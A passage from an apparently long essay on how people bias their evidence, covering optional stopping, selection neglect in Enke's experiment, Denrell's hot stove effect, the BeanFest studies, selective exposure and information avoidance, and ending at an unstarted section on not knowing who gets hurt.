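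Another answer is that her evidence has improved but her confidence need not rise, because she cannot tell that it has. Salow responds with a case in which she could tell. If she is popular, the friend presents a red wall and a real bird call. If she is not, he tosses a coin to decide which of the two to fake. On the externalist view of evidence, her confidence that she is popular should go to 1 if she is and to 2/3 if she isn't. She would know beforehand that it was going to rise, and it would be strange for her to refuse to raise it.

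Someone who denies the access principle can also accept that biased inquiry is possible. Salow allows for this, since he calls the principle a radical conclusion. Nilanjan Das, in *The Value of Biased Information*, argues that if evidence can include facts about the external world, and people should update by conditioning on it, then some biased inquiries are rational, and so gathering free evidence is not always worthwhile. This view of evidence is attractive partly because it seems to block scepticism, though Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Evidential externalism as an antidote to skepticism?*, thinks there is a much better response to the sceptic.

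Salow himself would prefer a compromise. In his doctoral dissertation, *Access and anticipation*, Salow (2015) proposes that people sometimes cannot tell what they should believe, but that rational people can never suspect this of themselves or see it coming, so nobody could plan to exploit it. He admits that this needs defending, because if people sometimes cannot tell what they should believe, it is hard to see why they could not suspect that this will happen to them.

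The dispute probably matters little for ordinary selective reading. The manager knows which letters she has read, and a newspaper reader knows which articles he skipped, so if their choices mislead them, it must be for some other reason.

### Stopping when the evidence is good enough

A person can also choose when to stop gathering evidence. Salow borrows a case from the philosopher Thomas Kelly in which someone wants to be at least 90 per cent sure of a pleasant claim and cares about no other difference in her confidence. She keeps inquiring until she reaches 90 per cent, then stops.

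Suppose she starts at 0.5 and updates correctly, and let $q$ be the probability that she ever reaches 0.9. Her final belief is at least 0.9 when she does and at least 0 when she doesn't. Since the average has to be 0.5,

$$0.5 \ge 0.9\,q, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q \le \tfrac{5}{9} \approx 0.56.$$

Her chance of ending up falsely reassured is much smaller. She stops at 0.9 or above with probability at most 5/9, and when she does, the claim is false at most one time in ten. The probability that she stops there and the claim is false is therefore at most 1/10 × 5/9 = 1/18. The claim had a 1/2 chance of being false, so if it is false, her chance of reaching 0.9 is at most (1/18) ÷ (1/2) = 1/9.

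To reach 0.9 in the full 5/9 of cases, she must be willing to keep collecting evidence until she either gets there or becomes certain that the claim is false. She becomes certain it is false in the other 4/9 of cases, so her average final belief is 5/9 × 0.9 + 4/9 × 0 = 0.5. An investigation that always settled the question would leave her above 0.9 half the time, so stopping early raises her chance of reaching at least 0.9 by less than six percentage points.

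Her wishes affect how often she ends up with the belief she wants, but they don't change what she believes on average. Salow therefore counts such an inquiry as motivated but possibly unbiased. Jerker Denrell has proved theorems about the reverse case, in which Bayesian learners stop sampling whatever disappoints them. Whether people actually stop sooner after welcome evidence is a question for experiments.

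A gambler who knows that a coin is either fair or biased towards heads can't guarantee evidence of bias by tossing it until heads outnumber tails. That will happen eventually, but the number of tosses is also evidence. If he needs 99 tosses and finishes with 50 heads and 49 tails, the result favours a fair coin over one that lands heads 60 per cent of the time by about 6 to 1. He is more likely to stop early, but then the result supports the bias only weakly.

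### Forgetting, acting and thinking

Salow limits his conclusion to inquiries in which people collect new evidence and keep track of it, which leaves out cases of forgetting. For example, a woman could ask a friend to tell her in a year that she is popular, and by then have forgotten that she asked. Simpler versions must be common. Salow remarks that fishing for compliments would be pointless if people were not so good at forgetting how hard they had tried and how often they had failed. Someone who remembers a striking news story but not the search that turned it up is in much the same position.

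He also sets aside actions that are themselves evidence. His example is smoking, which bears on whether the smoker will get lung cancer. Similarly, a man who wants to believe he is generous can give money to charity. While he is undecided, his average future belief still equals his present one, but once he chooses to give, he has better grounds for believing he is generous. Choosing a book doesn't have this effect unless the choice reveals something about the book's subject.

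Armchair thinking is the exception most relevant to Byrnes's account. A designer who asks himself why his widget might fail collects no new data, but tries to work out what follows from what he already knows. Salow's proof does not apply here because it assumes that people have already worked out everything that follows from what they know. Salow leaves open whether people can bias armchair inquiry on purpose, though he suspects it is at least much harder than it looks. For example, if the designer remembers that he gave up after ten seconds, finding no flaws should do little to reassure him.

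In *Rational Polarization* (2023), Kevin Dorst argues that even a rational person can expect her beliefs to drift when the evidence is ambiguous. He imagines her looking at a puzzle with some letters missing and trying to tell whether any word fits. If she finds a word, she is certain that one does. If she doesn't, she may wonder whether she has missed one, and it's unclear how confident she should be. Dorst thinks she should stay near 50 per cent confident that a word fits.

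Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of the puzzles have a solution and that she finds it half the time when there is one. She finds a word in a quarter of all cases. If she knew her own success rate, a failed search should lower her belief to 1/3, and her average belief after searching would be 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 0.5. But if a failed search lowers it only to 0.45, the average is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0.45, or about 0.59. Dorst argues that each search still makes her more accurate on average, since it sometimes leads to the truth and otherwise leaves her belief roughly where it was. Over many puzzles, however, she will predictably become confident that more than half have solutions, even though she doubted this at the start. He also reports an experiment that supports the effect.

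The disagreement is over whether someone who doesn't know how good she is at searching can be excused for responding only weakly when a search fails. A strict Bayesian would say that she should have at least a rough estimate of her success rate, and that with any estimate, her average belief after searching should equal her belief before it. Dorst answers that the standard Bayesian models only get this result by assuming that rational people are never unsure whether they have been rational. Either way, his example fits selective brainstorming quite well. A designer who looks for reasons to expect success has something definite to go on if he finds one, but barely changes his mind if he finds none.

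People can also scrutinise evidence against their beliefs more closely than evidence for them, which makes them more likely to find a reason to dismiss the opposing evidence. Fatollahi (2022) discusses this practice in *Conservative Treatment of Evidence*. By Salow's reasoning, a person who knows she does this should discount what she finds. For example, a flaw she took an hour to find in a study that challenges her belief should count for less if she would not have spent that hour on a study that supports it.

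### Readers who ignore the filter

Dorst also gives cases in which people can predict how their reading will change their minds. He had Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* and Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* on his shelf, and he could easily predict that Pinker's book would make him more optimistic about the economic system and Piketty's less optimistic. Anyone who spends an hour searching the internet for the causes of a strange lump will probably end up more worried.

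These predictions are consistent with Salow's view, which is about what the evidence supports. He agrees that Parfit's method might produce the desired belief, but only because people fail to account for how they got their evidence. This failure, called selection neglect, means treating filtered evidence as if it were a fair sample.

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Benjamin Enke (2020) measured how selected evidence affects people's estimates, in an experiment at the University of Bonn. A computer drew six numbers at random, with replacement, from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants had to estimate their average. Each participant saw one of the six and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. After a guess of "above", the computer showed every remaining number over 100, adding lower ones only if there were fewer than three. After a guess of "below", it did the reverse.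 Participants knew the rule and had to pass a test on it before starting. They could earn up to €18 for an accurate estimate.

In one of the eight tasks, the first number was 150, and the computer then showed 110, 150 and 110. After a guess of "above", the two missing numbers both had to be under 100, so they would average 70. Counting each as 70 gives an estimate of (520 + 140)/6 = 110, while averaging only the four visible numbers gives 130. A control group saw the same four numbers plus a 70 for each missing one, so it had the same information without having to infer anything. The mean estimate was 109.8 in the control group and 119.4 among those who saw the filtered numbers.

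Enke scored every estimate on a scale from 0, for a correct Bayesian answer, to 1, for averaging the numbers on the screen. Across all tasks, the 74 people who saw filtered numbers scored between 0.4 and 0.6 higher than the 38 in the control group, depending on the statistical method. Their mistakes cut their expected earnings from €10.32 to €6.33. A separate group first did six tasks with feedback, but this made no visible difference.

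Most participants fell into one of two groups, which the average score does not show. Enke pooled the original condition with two close variants and classified participants by the kind of answer they gave most often. Sixty per cent were either exactly Bayesian or exactly neglectful. Only about half of the participants were reasonably consistent across tasks, but 87 per cent of those were at one of these extremes, and few people consistently made a partial correction.

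Enke concludes that for many participants the missing numbers never came to mind. The arithmetic was not the main obstacle, since nearly 80 per cent answered correctly when he asked directly what the hidden numbers would average. In another version the computer drew eight numbers and showed four at random, so there was no filter to correct for and each missing number counted as 100. Many people still averaged only the numbers they could see. Neglect also increased when he made the visible numbers harder to add up while keeping every hidden number at 70.

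A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers that were not shown reduced the median score from 0.5 to 0.1 and the mean from 0.5 to 0.3, which supports this reading. Many people had only needed a reminder, but some evidently still struggled with the logic.

The result also appears outside Enke's puzzle. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong selection neglect in an investment game where people learned from other people's outcomes.

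Enke's participants had no reason to want a high or low number, and he paid them to be right, so selection neglect needs no motive. Once the manager's desire has led her to choose the praise folder, she can therefore misjudge the evidence through an ordinary error of reasoning. Her desire might also make that error harder to correct. She would correct it by thinking about the letters she left unopened, but on Byrnes's account she is likely to drop that thought because it is unpleasant. People with something at stake may then neglect the filter more than Enke's participants did, and be slower to remind themselves of it. His experiment cannot settle this, because its participants had no preferred conclusion.

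## The hot stove effect and the errors that avoidance leaves uncorrected

In Enke's experiment, a computer decided which numbers people saw. In everyday life, a person's opinion of something often determines how much more of it she sees. A diner who has a bad meal at a new restaurant usually doesn't go back. If the cook was having an unusually bad night, her opinion of the restaurant is too low, and it stays too low because she never eats there again. A diner who first visits on an unusually good night returns, eats several ordinary meals and lowers her opinion.

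Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain, who wrote about a cat that once sat on a hot stove lid and afterwards would not sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March wanted to explain why people and organisations often seem to avoid risk and resist change, without assuming they are cautious by nature.

Suppose one lake always yields three fish a day, and another yields either none or six with equal probability. Both lakes average the same, but half of the anglers who try the second catch nothing on their first day. If they go back to the first lake for good, they look cautious, although they care only about the number of fish. *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* applies the same reasoning to people who prefer a salaried job to founding a company. A risky option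 produces very poor results more often than a safe one with the same average, so more people abandon it before they learn what it is worth.

### Two draws, then ten or one

The diner and the anglers stop sampling altogether, but Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that beliefs become biased even if a bad impression only makes the later sample smaller. For example, a firm disappointed by graduates of one university may still hire a few of them when it cannot fill its places from elsewhere.

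In his main example, a learner wants to know the average payoff of an option. The payoffs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. She takes two draws. If their average is positive, she takes ten more, and otherwise she takes only one more. She then averages all her draws, weighting them equally.

Suppose the first two draws average +1, for a total of 2. The next ten draws have an expected total of zero, so her final average should be about 2/12, or 1/6. If the first two draws instead average −1, she takes only one more draw, and her final average should be about −2/3. An unlucky start therefore shifts her final average more than a lucky one does, because she takes fewer draws afterward to dilute it.

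Lucky and unlucky starts are equally common, and the average of the first two draws is typically about 0.564 above or below zero. A lucky start of that size shrinks to 0.564 × 1/6 = 0.094, and an unlucky one to −0.564 × 2/3 = −0.376. The expected final average is the mean of these two results, −0.141. The true value is 0, so she underestimates the option by about a seventh of a standard deviation.

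Denrell's general formula for this kind of rule can be written as

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar{x}_2] = -\left(\frac{k}{k+l} - \frac{k}{k+h}\right)\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi k}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{k c^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\bar{x}_2$ is the final average, $k$ is the number of first draws and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the payoffs. The learner takes $h$ more draws if her first average is above a threshold $c$, and $l$ more if it is not. The two fractions in the bracket are the weights that the first draws keep after a bad start and after a good one, which are 2/3 and 1/6 in the example. The bias disappears when $h$ equals $l$. It grows with $\sigma$, because more variable payoffs produce more extreme first impressions. A threshold far from the true mean makes it smaller, since nearly all learners then take the same number of further draws.

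Denrell reports that 58.7 per cent of learners end with a negative average when $\sigma$ is 1, and 58.3 per cent when it is 5. The difference looks like simulation noise, because changing $\sigma$ rescales every draw without changing its sign, and an exact calculation gives 58.5 per cent in both cases.

The result does not depend on the normal distribution or on a sharp threshold. Let $u$ be the true mean, $\bar{x}_1$ the first average, and $w$ the share of all the draws that come from the first period. Then

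$$\mathbb{E}[\bar{x}_2] = u + \mathrm{Cov}(\bar{x}_1, w).$$

If a better first impression leads to a larger second sample, $w$ is small when $\bar{x}_1$ is high and large when it is low. The covariance is therefore negative, and the final average is too low in expectation. Denrell proves this for any payoff distribution, as long as the second sample always grows with the first average. He also proves it for learners who give more weight to recent payoffs, if their starting belief is unbiased. The bias fades as the number of draws increases, but it persists if the learner stops drawing completely.

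Every draw has an expected value of zero, whatever came before it, so a learner who discarded her first two draws and averaged only the later ones would have no bias. There would also be almost no bias if thousands of learners pooled and averaged all their draws, because the ten draws that follow a lucky start would count ten times as much as the one that follows an unlucky start. The bias arises when each learner averages her own draws separately, because those who began badly have few later draws to offset the first ones.

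Unlike Enke's participants, Denrell's learner has no hidden numbers to allow for, because she sees every draw.

### What happens to a Bayesian

A Bayesian would trust a small sample less than a large one, which might seem to solve the problem. In Denrell's Bayesian version, each learner faces a different option, and the learners know that the options' true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Their final beliefs average exactly 0 by the martingale property, no matter how the size of the second sample depends on the first impression.

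Even so, most of them end up with a negative belief. With the same rule of two draws and then ten or one, the share is 53.4 per cent when the payoffs have a variance of 1. Denrell gives 57.7 per cent for noisier payoffs, which he describes as having a variance of 5. However, that figure fits a standard deviation of 5, whereas a variance of 5 would give about 56 per cent.

A learner with a bad start has only three draws, so she keeps her estimate close to 0, while a learner with a good start has twelve, which can justify an estimate much further from 0. Many slightly negative beliefs therefore balance a smaller number of strongly positive ones. More than half of the learners think their option is worth less than 0, even though they all know that only half of the options are.

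None of them has made a mistake, but a researcher who counted opinions would find more pessimists than optimists and might blame the pessimists' reasoning. Asking how confident each person was would help, because the pessimists should be less sure.

"Unbiased" here means only unbiased on average across all the options a learner might have faced. Suppose payoffs have a variance of 1 and someone faces an option worth 5. After one draw, her estimate will average 2.5, because she weights the draw and her prior expectation of 0 equally. Bayesians routinely underestimate exceptionally good options at first, and they keep doing so if they stop sampling early.

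### When bad news prompts more sampling

The bias changes direction if people take more draws after a bad start than after a good one. With ten further draws after a negative average and one after a positive average, Denrell's formula gives +0.141. Most Bayesians would then finish above the prior mean.

For example, a man takes his blood pressure twice. If the readings are high, he takes ten more to make sure, and if they are low, he takes one more and stops. On average, he will record a figure that is too low, because the extra readings correct results that are high by chance more than those that are low by chance.

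He and the diner both dislike bad news, but she can eat somewhere else, while he can't switch to a different blood pressure. People may therefore become too pessimistic about things they can easily leave, and too optimistic about things they are stuck with and keep rechecking. The prediction of too much optimism depends on people checking bad news more thoroughly than good news, which Denrell's theorems assume.

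### Good beans and bad beans

The best-known laboratory test is a computer game called BeanFest. Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, asked 88 students to survive in a world that contained only beans, which varied in shape and number of speckles. Some kinds added 10 units of energy when eaten and others took 10 away, but players found out what a bean did only if they ate it. Each turn also used up one unit, so nobody could survive by refusing every bean. Players saw 36 beans three times each and could earn up to $5, depending on how much energy they had left.

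Afterwards, the players sorted beans into good and bad without feedback. They classified 77 per cent of the bad beans correctly but only 61 per cent of the good ones (guessing would have given 50 per cent). During the game, they had learned to avoid more of the bad beans, but they ate no more of the good beans at the end than at the beginning.

Fazio and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether people remember the bad beans better simply because they pay more attention to losses. Half of the 208 participants also learned how each rejected bean would have changed their score. The gap between good and bad beans disappeared in this group and remained large in the other. If losses were more memorable, the gap should have appeared in both groups. Whether the instructions described the game as winning points or as avoiding losing them also made no difference.

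Two further experiments changed how willing players were to try beans. In one, some players solved mazes in which an animal had to reach food, while others solved mazes in which it had to escape a predator. The first group accepted 69 per cent of the beans and the second 56 per cent. In the other, players accepted 73 per cent when good beans added 10 points and bad ones subtracted 2, and 63 per cent when good beans added 2 and bad ones subtracted 10. In both experiments, the players who tried more beans had a smaller gap, and statistical analysis suggested that the extra sampling accounted for the difference.

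The last experiment is the closest to the diner's mistake. Before the game, 75 students read notes, supposedly from earlier players, some saying that round beans with few speckles were good and others saying they were bad. For some students the advice was false. Those who wrongly expected the beans to be good tried them, and by the fourth encounter avoided them as often as students who had been correctly warned. Those who wrongly expected the beans to be bad mostly left them alone through all 15 encounters and still misjudged them at the end. Among students for whom the beans really were good, the number of times a student tried them correlated at 0.89 with how accurately that student judged them later. In an earlier version, a milder note from a single player had no overall effect because about half of the participants ignored it.

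Avoidance does not explain all of the pessimism in the game. Participants also tended to call unfamiliar beans bad when these were midway between known good and known bad ones, even when they had received feedback on every bean. Fazio and colleagues attribute this to a separate tendency to weight resemblance to something bad more heavily. *Connectionist Simulation of Attitude Learning*, by Eiser, Fazio and colleagues, also reports the learning gap in a small neural network, but the network did not show this extra bias toward classifying unfamiliar beans as bad.

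The players generally did well despite their mistakes. They ate more good beans than bad ones, but they came away thinking that the world contained more bad beans than it did. By avoiding everything doubtful, they missed some good beans but also kept away from many bad ones.

### Trusting strangers

People are harder to judge than beans, but the feedback works in much the same way. Someone who refuses to lend money to a stranger never learns whether the stranger would have repaid it.

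Fetchenhauer and Dunning tested this in *Why So Cynical?* (2010). Participants watched short videos of other people and decided whether to trust each of them in a game played for money. According to a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, participants underestimated how many of these people were trustworthy, even when they could earn money for accurate estimates. Participants who then learned how every person had behaved, including those they had not trusted, became less cynical than participants who learned this only about the people they had trusted or who learned nothing.

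Participants who received no feedback were cynical too, so the distrust probably predated the experiment. The experiment shows that selective feedback does less than full feedback to correct that distrust. Years of similar one-sided experience could have produced it, but the experiment did not test this.

Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are*, which describes later work by Fetchenhauer and colleagues, mentions an alternative explanation. People may have evolved to err on the side of suspicion because trusting a cheat can do more harm than turning away an honest person. Both explanations can be true, since a suspicious person also gets less of the feedback that could change her mind. But if suspicion were only a fixed safeguard, full feedback should have made little difference to it.

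### Where the effect weakens

The hot stove effect depends on people avoiding an option after a bad outcome, which they do not always do. Biele, Erev and Ert (2009), in *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, studied choices between a safe and a risky option whose prospects changed over time. In two experiments, the typical participant did not learn to avoid risk, contrary to what the effect predicts. People were more likely to repeat a risky choice after a win than after a loss. But even after a loss, they were more likely to choose the risky option again than to switch to it after a safe choice.

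One loss was therefore not enough to drive most people away. A changing environment also gives them a reason to return, since a bad option may have improved. A diner who hears that the restaurant has a new cook might try it again.

*Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* (2022) measured how much missing feedback matters when an option gradually improves or gets worse. Among people who saw only the results of their own choices, 44 per cent of later choices were correct when the option was improving and 67 per cent when it was getting worse. The hot stove effect predicts this gap, because people who have given up on an option cannot see it improve. Among people who also saw the results of the option they did not choose, the figures were 52 and 64 per cent. Seeing both results roughly halved the gap, from 23 points to 12, so something else must account for the rest.

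In a balloon-inflating task, *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience* (2021) found that people who began with bad luck kept pumping less after their luck returned to normal, but their caution weakened over time. Although they pumped cautiously, they kept getting balloons that held more air than the first ones, and these recent experiences may have encouraged them. This fits Denrell's point that the bias fades when people sample less but don't stop.

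In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) looked at how a false preference survives when the options are identical. Participants first watched 16 draws from two bags of coloured balls, 12 from one bag and 4 from the other. Both bags held three balls of one colour for every ball of the other, but people tended to associate the common colour with the bag they had seen more often. They then made 84 draws of their own, for money that depended on the colour.

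In the experiment with 301 participants, balls of one colour lost them points and balls of the other had no effect. When only a quarter of the balls carried a loss, people still believed at the end that the bags differed, by an average of 7 percentage points. When three quarters did, the believed difference fell to 1 percentage point. People have little reason to try the other bag when losses are rare, but frequent losses make them switch and discover that the bags are alike. In a separate experiment with 300 people, where one colour earned points and no ball lost any, the false belief faded in both groups, to 4 and 2 percentage points.

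Vanlooy and colleagues suggest that false impressions last longer when people try to avoid harm than when they pursue rewards. Their evidence for this is thin, because the 7 points left in one experiment are close to the 4 points left in the other, and the researchers did not test whether the two results differed.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. *Hot Stove Effect*, an online summary of Denrell's research, cites a 2016 study by Dittmar and Duchin of chief executives and finance chiefs. Those who had worked at a firm that went bankrupt or suffered another financial shock later took on less debt and invested less. They may have cut back on risk too soon, but they may also have learned something true about debt that luckier managers had not. They could also still learn about risk by watching other firms.

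### Wanting a good meal

The diner's belief depends on what she wants. If she didn't care about food, she would have no reason to favour either restaurant, and she would tend to correct her mistakes about both. But she has only an outcome preference, which is to eat well. She would be delighted to learn that the restaurant is good, yet she ends up believing that it is bad.

This is selective data acquisition without motivated reasoning in the narrower sense, because she has no directional goal. Her desire affects which data she gets, and the data lead her to a conclusion she would rather not reach. Something similar happens in house sparrows, which probably have no opinions to protect. In *The role of beginner's luck in learning to prefer risky patches*, Ilan, Katsnelson and colleagues (2013) found that sparrows came to prefer sand wells with constant or variable amounts of food depending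 on their luck while searching. Many avoided the variable wells even though these were profitable.

The effect can still look like motivated reasoning. A person meets members of his own group every day whether he likes them or not, so he gets further chances to correct a bad first impression. He can avoid outsiders after one unpleasant encounter, which leaves his bad impression of them uncorrected. He may therefore come to think better of his own group than of others. Denrell offers this as an alternative to explanations that rely on a wish to think well of one's own side.

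Giving a person information about the outsiders he has been avoiding, without requiring him to meet them, would help separate the two explanations. If he only wants pleasant company, he should welcome the information and change his mind, as the bean players did when they received full feedback. If he wants to keep believing that outsiders are unpleasant, he has a reason to ignore the information or find fault with it.

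Both processes may be at work in the manager who reads only praise. Suppose the first complaints she opened were unusually rude, but most of the others are mild and would help her fix the product. Because she has stopped opening complaints, she remains too pessimistic about what reading them is like and too optimistic about the product.

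## How people choose and avoid sources of information

Psychologists have long studied selective exposure, a preference for sources that people expect to agree with them. In a typical experiment, participants state an opinion or make a decision, such as whether to extend a store manager's contract. They then choose what to read from a list of article titles, half supporting their view and half challenging it. Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance predicts selective exposure because people who have committed themselves to a view want to avoid the discomfort of thoughts that conflict with it.

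### Choosing what agrees

Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, combined 91 studies with just under 8,000 participants. They found a moderate preference for supporting information, with an average effect size $d$ of 0.36. This converts into odds as follows:

$$\text{odds} = e^{1.81\,d} = e^{1.81 \times 0.36} \approx 1.92.$$

If someone can read only one article, odds of 1.92 to 1 mean that they pick one that supports their view about 66 per cent of the time. Albarracín told the University of Illinois News Bureau it was good news that people were willing to seek out the other side close to one time in three.

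A preference of this size can still mislead someone who forgets how she chose what to read. Suppose the manager receives her four happy letters and six complaints, and reads all the happy ones but only two of the complaints, a ratio of two to one, which is close to the average in these studies. If she treats the six letters as a fair sample, she will put the probability of success at 64 per cent (odds of 16 to 9). If she had read all ten, she would have put it at 2 per cent.

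Hart and colleagues inferred people's motives from the results rather than observing them directly. They coded each study for conditions that should make people keener to defend an opinion or to get it right. The original experimenters had manipulated some of these conditions and only measured others. The preference for supportive information was stronger on issues tied to people's values, such as abortion, than on other issues (0.51 against 0.24). It was weaker when people had just received support for their view (0.16), perhaps because they had less need for more. But people whose view had just been challenged did not show a stronger preference than those whose view had been neither supported nor challenged, contrary to a simple account of defensiveness.

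If the doctor who puts off reading an article against her diet is protecting her belief, she should avoid strong opposing articles more than weak ones. The preference for supporting articles was about 0.4 in studies that attributed the articles to experts, and it disappeared in studies that attributed them to novices or ordinary members of the public. This fits the defensive account, but nearly every study made both sides strong or both sides weak. People may therefore have been drawn to good supporting articles without avoiding good opposing ones, and they had little reason to prefer either side when both looked worthless. Lowin's 1969 experiment is more specific evidence for the defensive account, because people chose more opposing information when they thought it would be easy to refute.

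Selective exposure may come from trust rather than motivated reasoning. A reader who is 90 per cent sure that a diet works has reason to think that a website denying it is mistaken, and perhaps unreliable in general, so she might choose a website that agrees with her because she wants accurate information. If trust were the main explanation, the most confident people should show the strongest preference for agreement. Hart and colleagues found the reverse, with an effect of 0.23 among confident people and 0.45 among unconfident ones. This is evidence against trust as the main explanation, but it is not decisive, because the studies defined confidence in several ways and some used mood or anxiety as a stand-in.

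People may also choose supporting articles because they find them more useful. When a task such as preparing for a debate made the opposing information more useful, the preference reversed to −0.39, or roughly two to one in favour of the other side. This figure comes from only 11 of the 300 groups of participants. Hart and colleagues attribute the reversal to a wish for accuracy, but a debater may read the other side's arguments only to rebut them. In most of the remaining groups, participants had no task that the information could help with, and Hart and colleagues counted the two sides as equally useful, though some participants may have found one side more useful. People did not become more even-handed when the issue could affect them personally, so carelessness about unimportant questions is unlikely to explain the whole preference for supporting information.

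Outside the laboratory, people may mostly read material they agree with because their friends and local newspapers supply it. Experiments avoid this problem by offering equal numbers of articles on each side. *Conservative bias, selective political exposure and truly false consensus beliefs* (2021) considers whether supply explains which sources Germans used to follow the refugee crisis. It rejects this explanation because people's political ideology predicted which sources they selected, and it suggests that a sense of threat may have motivated them. But the researchers inferred this motive, and ideology also affects which sources people trust, which could explain the same choices.

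Most of these studies cannot separate the effect of what people wish were true from the effect of what they already think, because people usually like the opinions they already have. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* points out that much of the early work looked only at people who had already made a decision. Such people want to have decided well, but they also have the reasons that led to their decision. *When freedom of choice leads to bias* (2022) comes closer to separating the two effects. People who were led to think that their health might be at risk tended to select reassuring information, possibly even when it conflicted with their own opinion. The threat gave them a new reason to want good news without first giving them a favourable opinion to defend. The researchers call these conclusions tentative.

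### Bad news about money and health

People sometimes avoid a source altogether. Information avoidance means declining free and relevant information because of what one might learn from it. Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2021), in *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, describe a well-documented "ostrich effect" among investors, who tend to check the value of their portfolios when markets are up but not when they are down. The paper cites work by Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi and by Sicherman and colleagues.

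Trust can't explain why investors check their accounts more often in rising markets than in falling ones, because account statements are equally accurate in both. Usefulness might explain it, since an investor who plans to sell after a rise has a practical reason to look. People also check their bank accounts more often just after payday, when looking may be pleasant but many of them also have bills to pay. No experimenter controlled the markets or the investors' wishes, so it is an inference that investors look less because they dislike bad news. That inference would be more convincing for investors who look often in rising markets but rarely trade.

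The stakes are higher for people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disease. The child of an affected parent usually has a one in two chance of inheriting it, and a genetic test can show whether they have long before symptoms appear. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey studied people at risk who decline the test. Although the disease is incurable, the result could matter for decisions about children, work and savings. But some people may expect to live the same way whatever the result, or worry about who else might see it, so researchers again have to infer a preference for not knowing from the refusal.

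A person who accepts that her risk is one in two can't expect a test to make her more pessimistic on average, because her expected belief after the test equals her belief before it (the martingale property). Golman and colleagues describe several theories of why she might still refuse the test.

One reason to avoid a medical test is that certainty of bad news may hurt more than certainty of good news helps. Suppose a woman has a 50% chance of having a disease, and that knowing she has it would feel like −100, knowing she is free of it like 0, and not knowing like −30. Taking the test then has an expected value of −50, which is worse than her present −30.

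Another explanation is optimism, which Golman and colleagues associate with Oster and her co-authors. Without a test result, a person can believe that her chances are better than one in two. The test would take this belief away, so she has a belief preference in the full sense. If she has persuaded herself that her risk is only 10 per cent, then on average, the result would raise it.

Golman and colleagues prefer a third explanation, in which news changes how much people think about a question. They divide the desire for information into three parts:

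$$D = D_{\text{use}} + D_{\text{curiosity}} + D_{\text{attention}}.$$

The first part is the value of the information for later decisions. The second is the benefit of being less uncertain, with attention held constant. The third is the benefit or harm of thinking more about the answer, with the belief held constant.

An investor who expects to have lost about 10 per cent shows how the third part works. Let the unpleasantness of a belief be the size of the loss multiplied by the attention she gives it. Before she looks, her attention has a weight of 1 and she feels −10. Looking would raise the weight to 3, and on average she would feel −30. If satisfying her curiosity is worth +5 and the information has no practical use, then

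$$D = 0 + 5 - 20 = -15,$$

and she leaves the account alone. With an expected gain of 10 per cent, the last part would be +20 and the total +25, so she would look.

In this example, the investor's estimate of her loss has not changed, and she may not want it to. She only wants to think about the loss less. People can therefore avoid information without wanting to believe anything false or unjustified, and avoidance does not by itself show that someone is optimistic. If the investor has actually lost only 2 per cent, not looking leaves her too pessimistic, like the diner who never returns to the restaurant.

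### Curiosity, importance and pleasantness

Golman and colleagues tested their theory in five online experiments with 2,361 participants. The information was useless for any later decision, and participants had to spend time or effort to get it.

In the first two experiments, people tried to solve picture puzzles and could earn $2 for solving three. The last puzzle was difficult, and those who failed it could ask to see the answer, but they had to keep clicking "yes" without knowing how many clicks it would take. People had little reason to prefer one answer to another, so a preferred belief could hardly affect whether they chose to see it.

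One of these experiments varied how much the last puzzle mattered. For some participants the other two puzzles were easy, so the last one usually decided whether they got the bonus. For the rest, the other two were also hard. Participants already knew they had lost the bonus when they were offered the chance to see the answer. The first group clicked 5.7 times on average, compared with 4.3 times in the second. The ten clicks needed to see the answer were completed by 25 per cent of the first group and 14 per cent of the second.

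The other puzzle experiment varied how fresh the question was in people's minds. People who received the offer immediately clicked an average of 4.3 times out of a possible five, while those who received it the next day clicked 3.2 times. Someone who leaves an account unopened for a week may therefore just have stopped wondering about it.

The remaining three experiments used a test of how well people recognise emotions in photographs of faces. To learn their exact score, participants had to complete a dull, unpaid task lasting about three minutes. When a $1 bonus depended on reaching a certain score, 42 per cent completed the task, compared with 31 per cent when the bonus was five cents. Participants would learn whether they had won the bonus even if they skipped the task, and they thought they were about equally likely to win in both conditions. The larger bonus therefore seems to have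 made people more willing to find out their score because the score felt more important, rather than because they expected more pleasant news.

In another of these experiments, participants received the offer by email either within 15 minutes or a day later. In all, 46 per cent of the first group and 37 per cent of the second started the task, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was clearer among people who responded within an hour.

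The last experiment varied how pleasant the news was likely to be by giving some people an easy version of the test and others a hard one. They then saw two possible scores, one of which was theirs, next to the scores of earlier test-takers. Of those who had taken the easy test, 58.5 per cent completed the extra task to find out which score was theirs, compared with 43.7 per cent of those who had taken the hard one.

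Golman and colleagues also divided participants by the scores on offer. The task was completed by 60 per cent of participants when both scores were above average, 54 per cent when one was above and the other below, and 39 per cent when both were below. However, these groups depended partly on people's ability, so only the comparison between the easy and hard tests was fully random.

The experimenters changed the score participants expected but not the score they wanted, which was presumably always a high one. The result may also have arisen because the unpaid task required people to guess the ages of 15 strangers, and someone who has just struggled with 40 faces may not want to see more. An unpaid task unrelated to faces would remove this problem.

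Curiosity was strong even among people expecting bad news, since nearly four in ten did three minutes of unpaid work to learn which disappointing score was theirs. The others did not necessarily avoid information in the strict sense, because they may not have wanted to do the work.

### Not knowing who gets hurt

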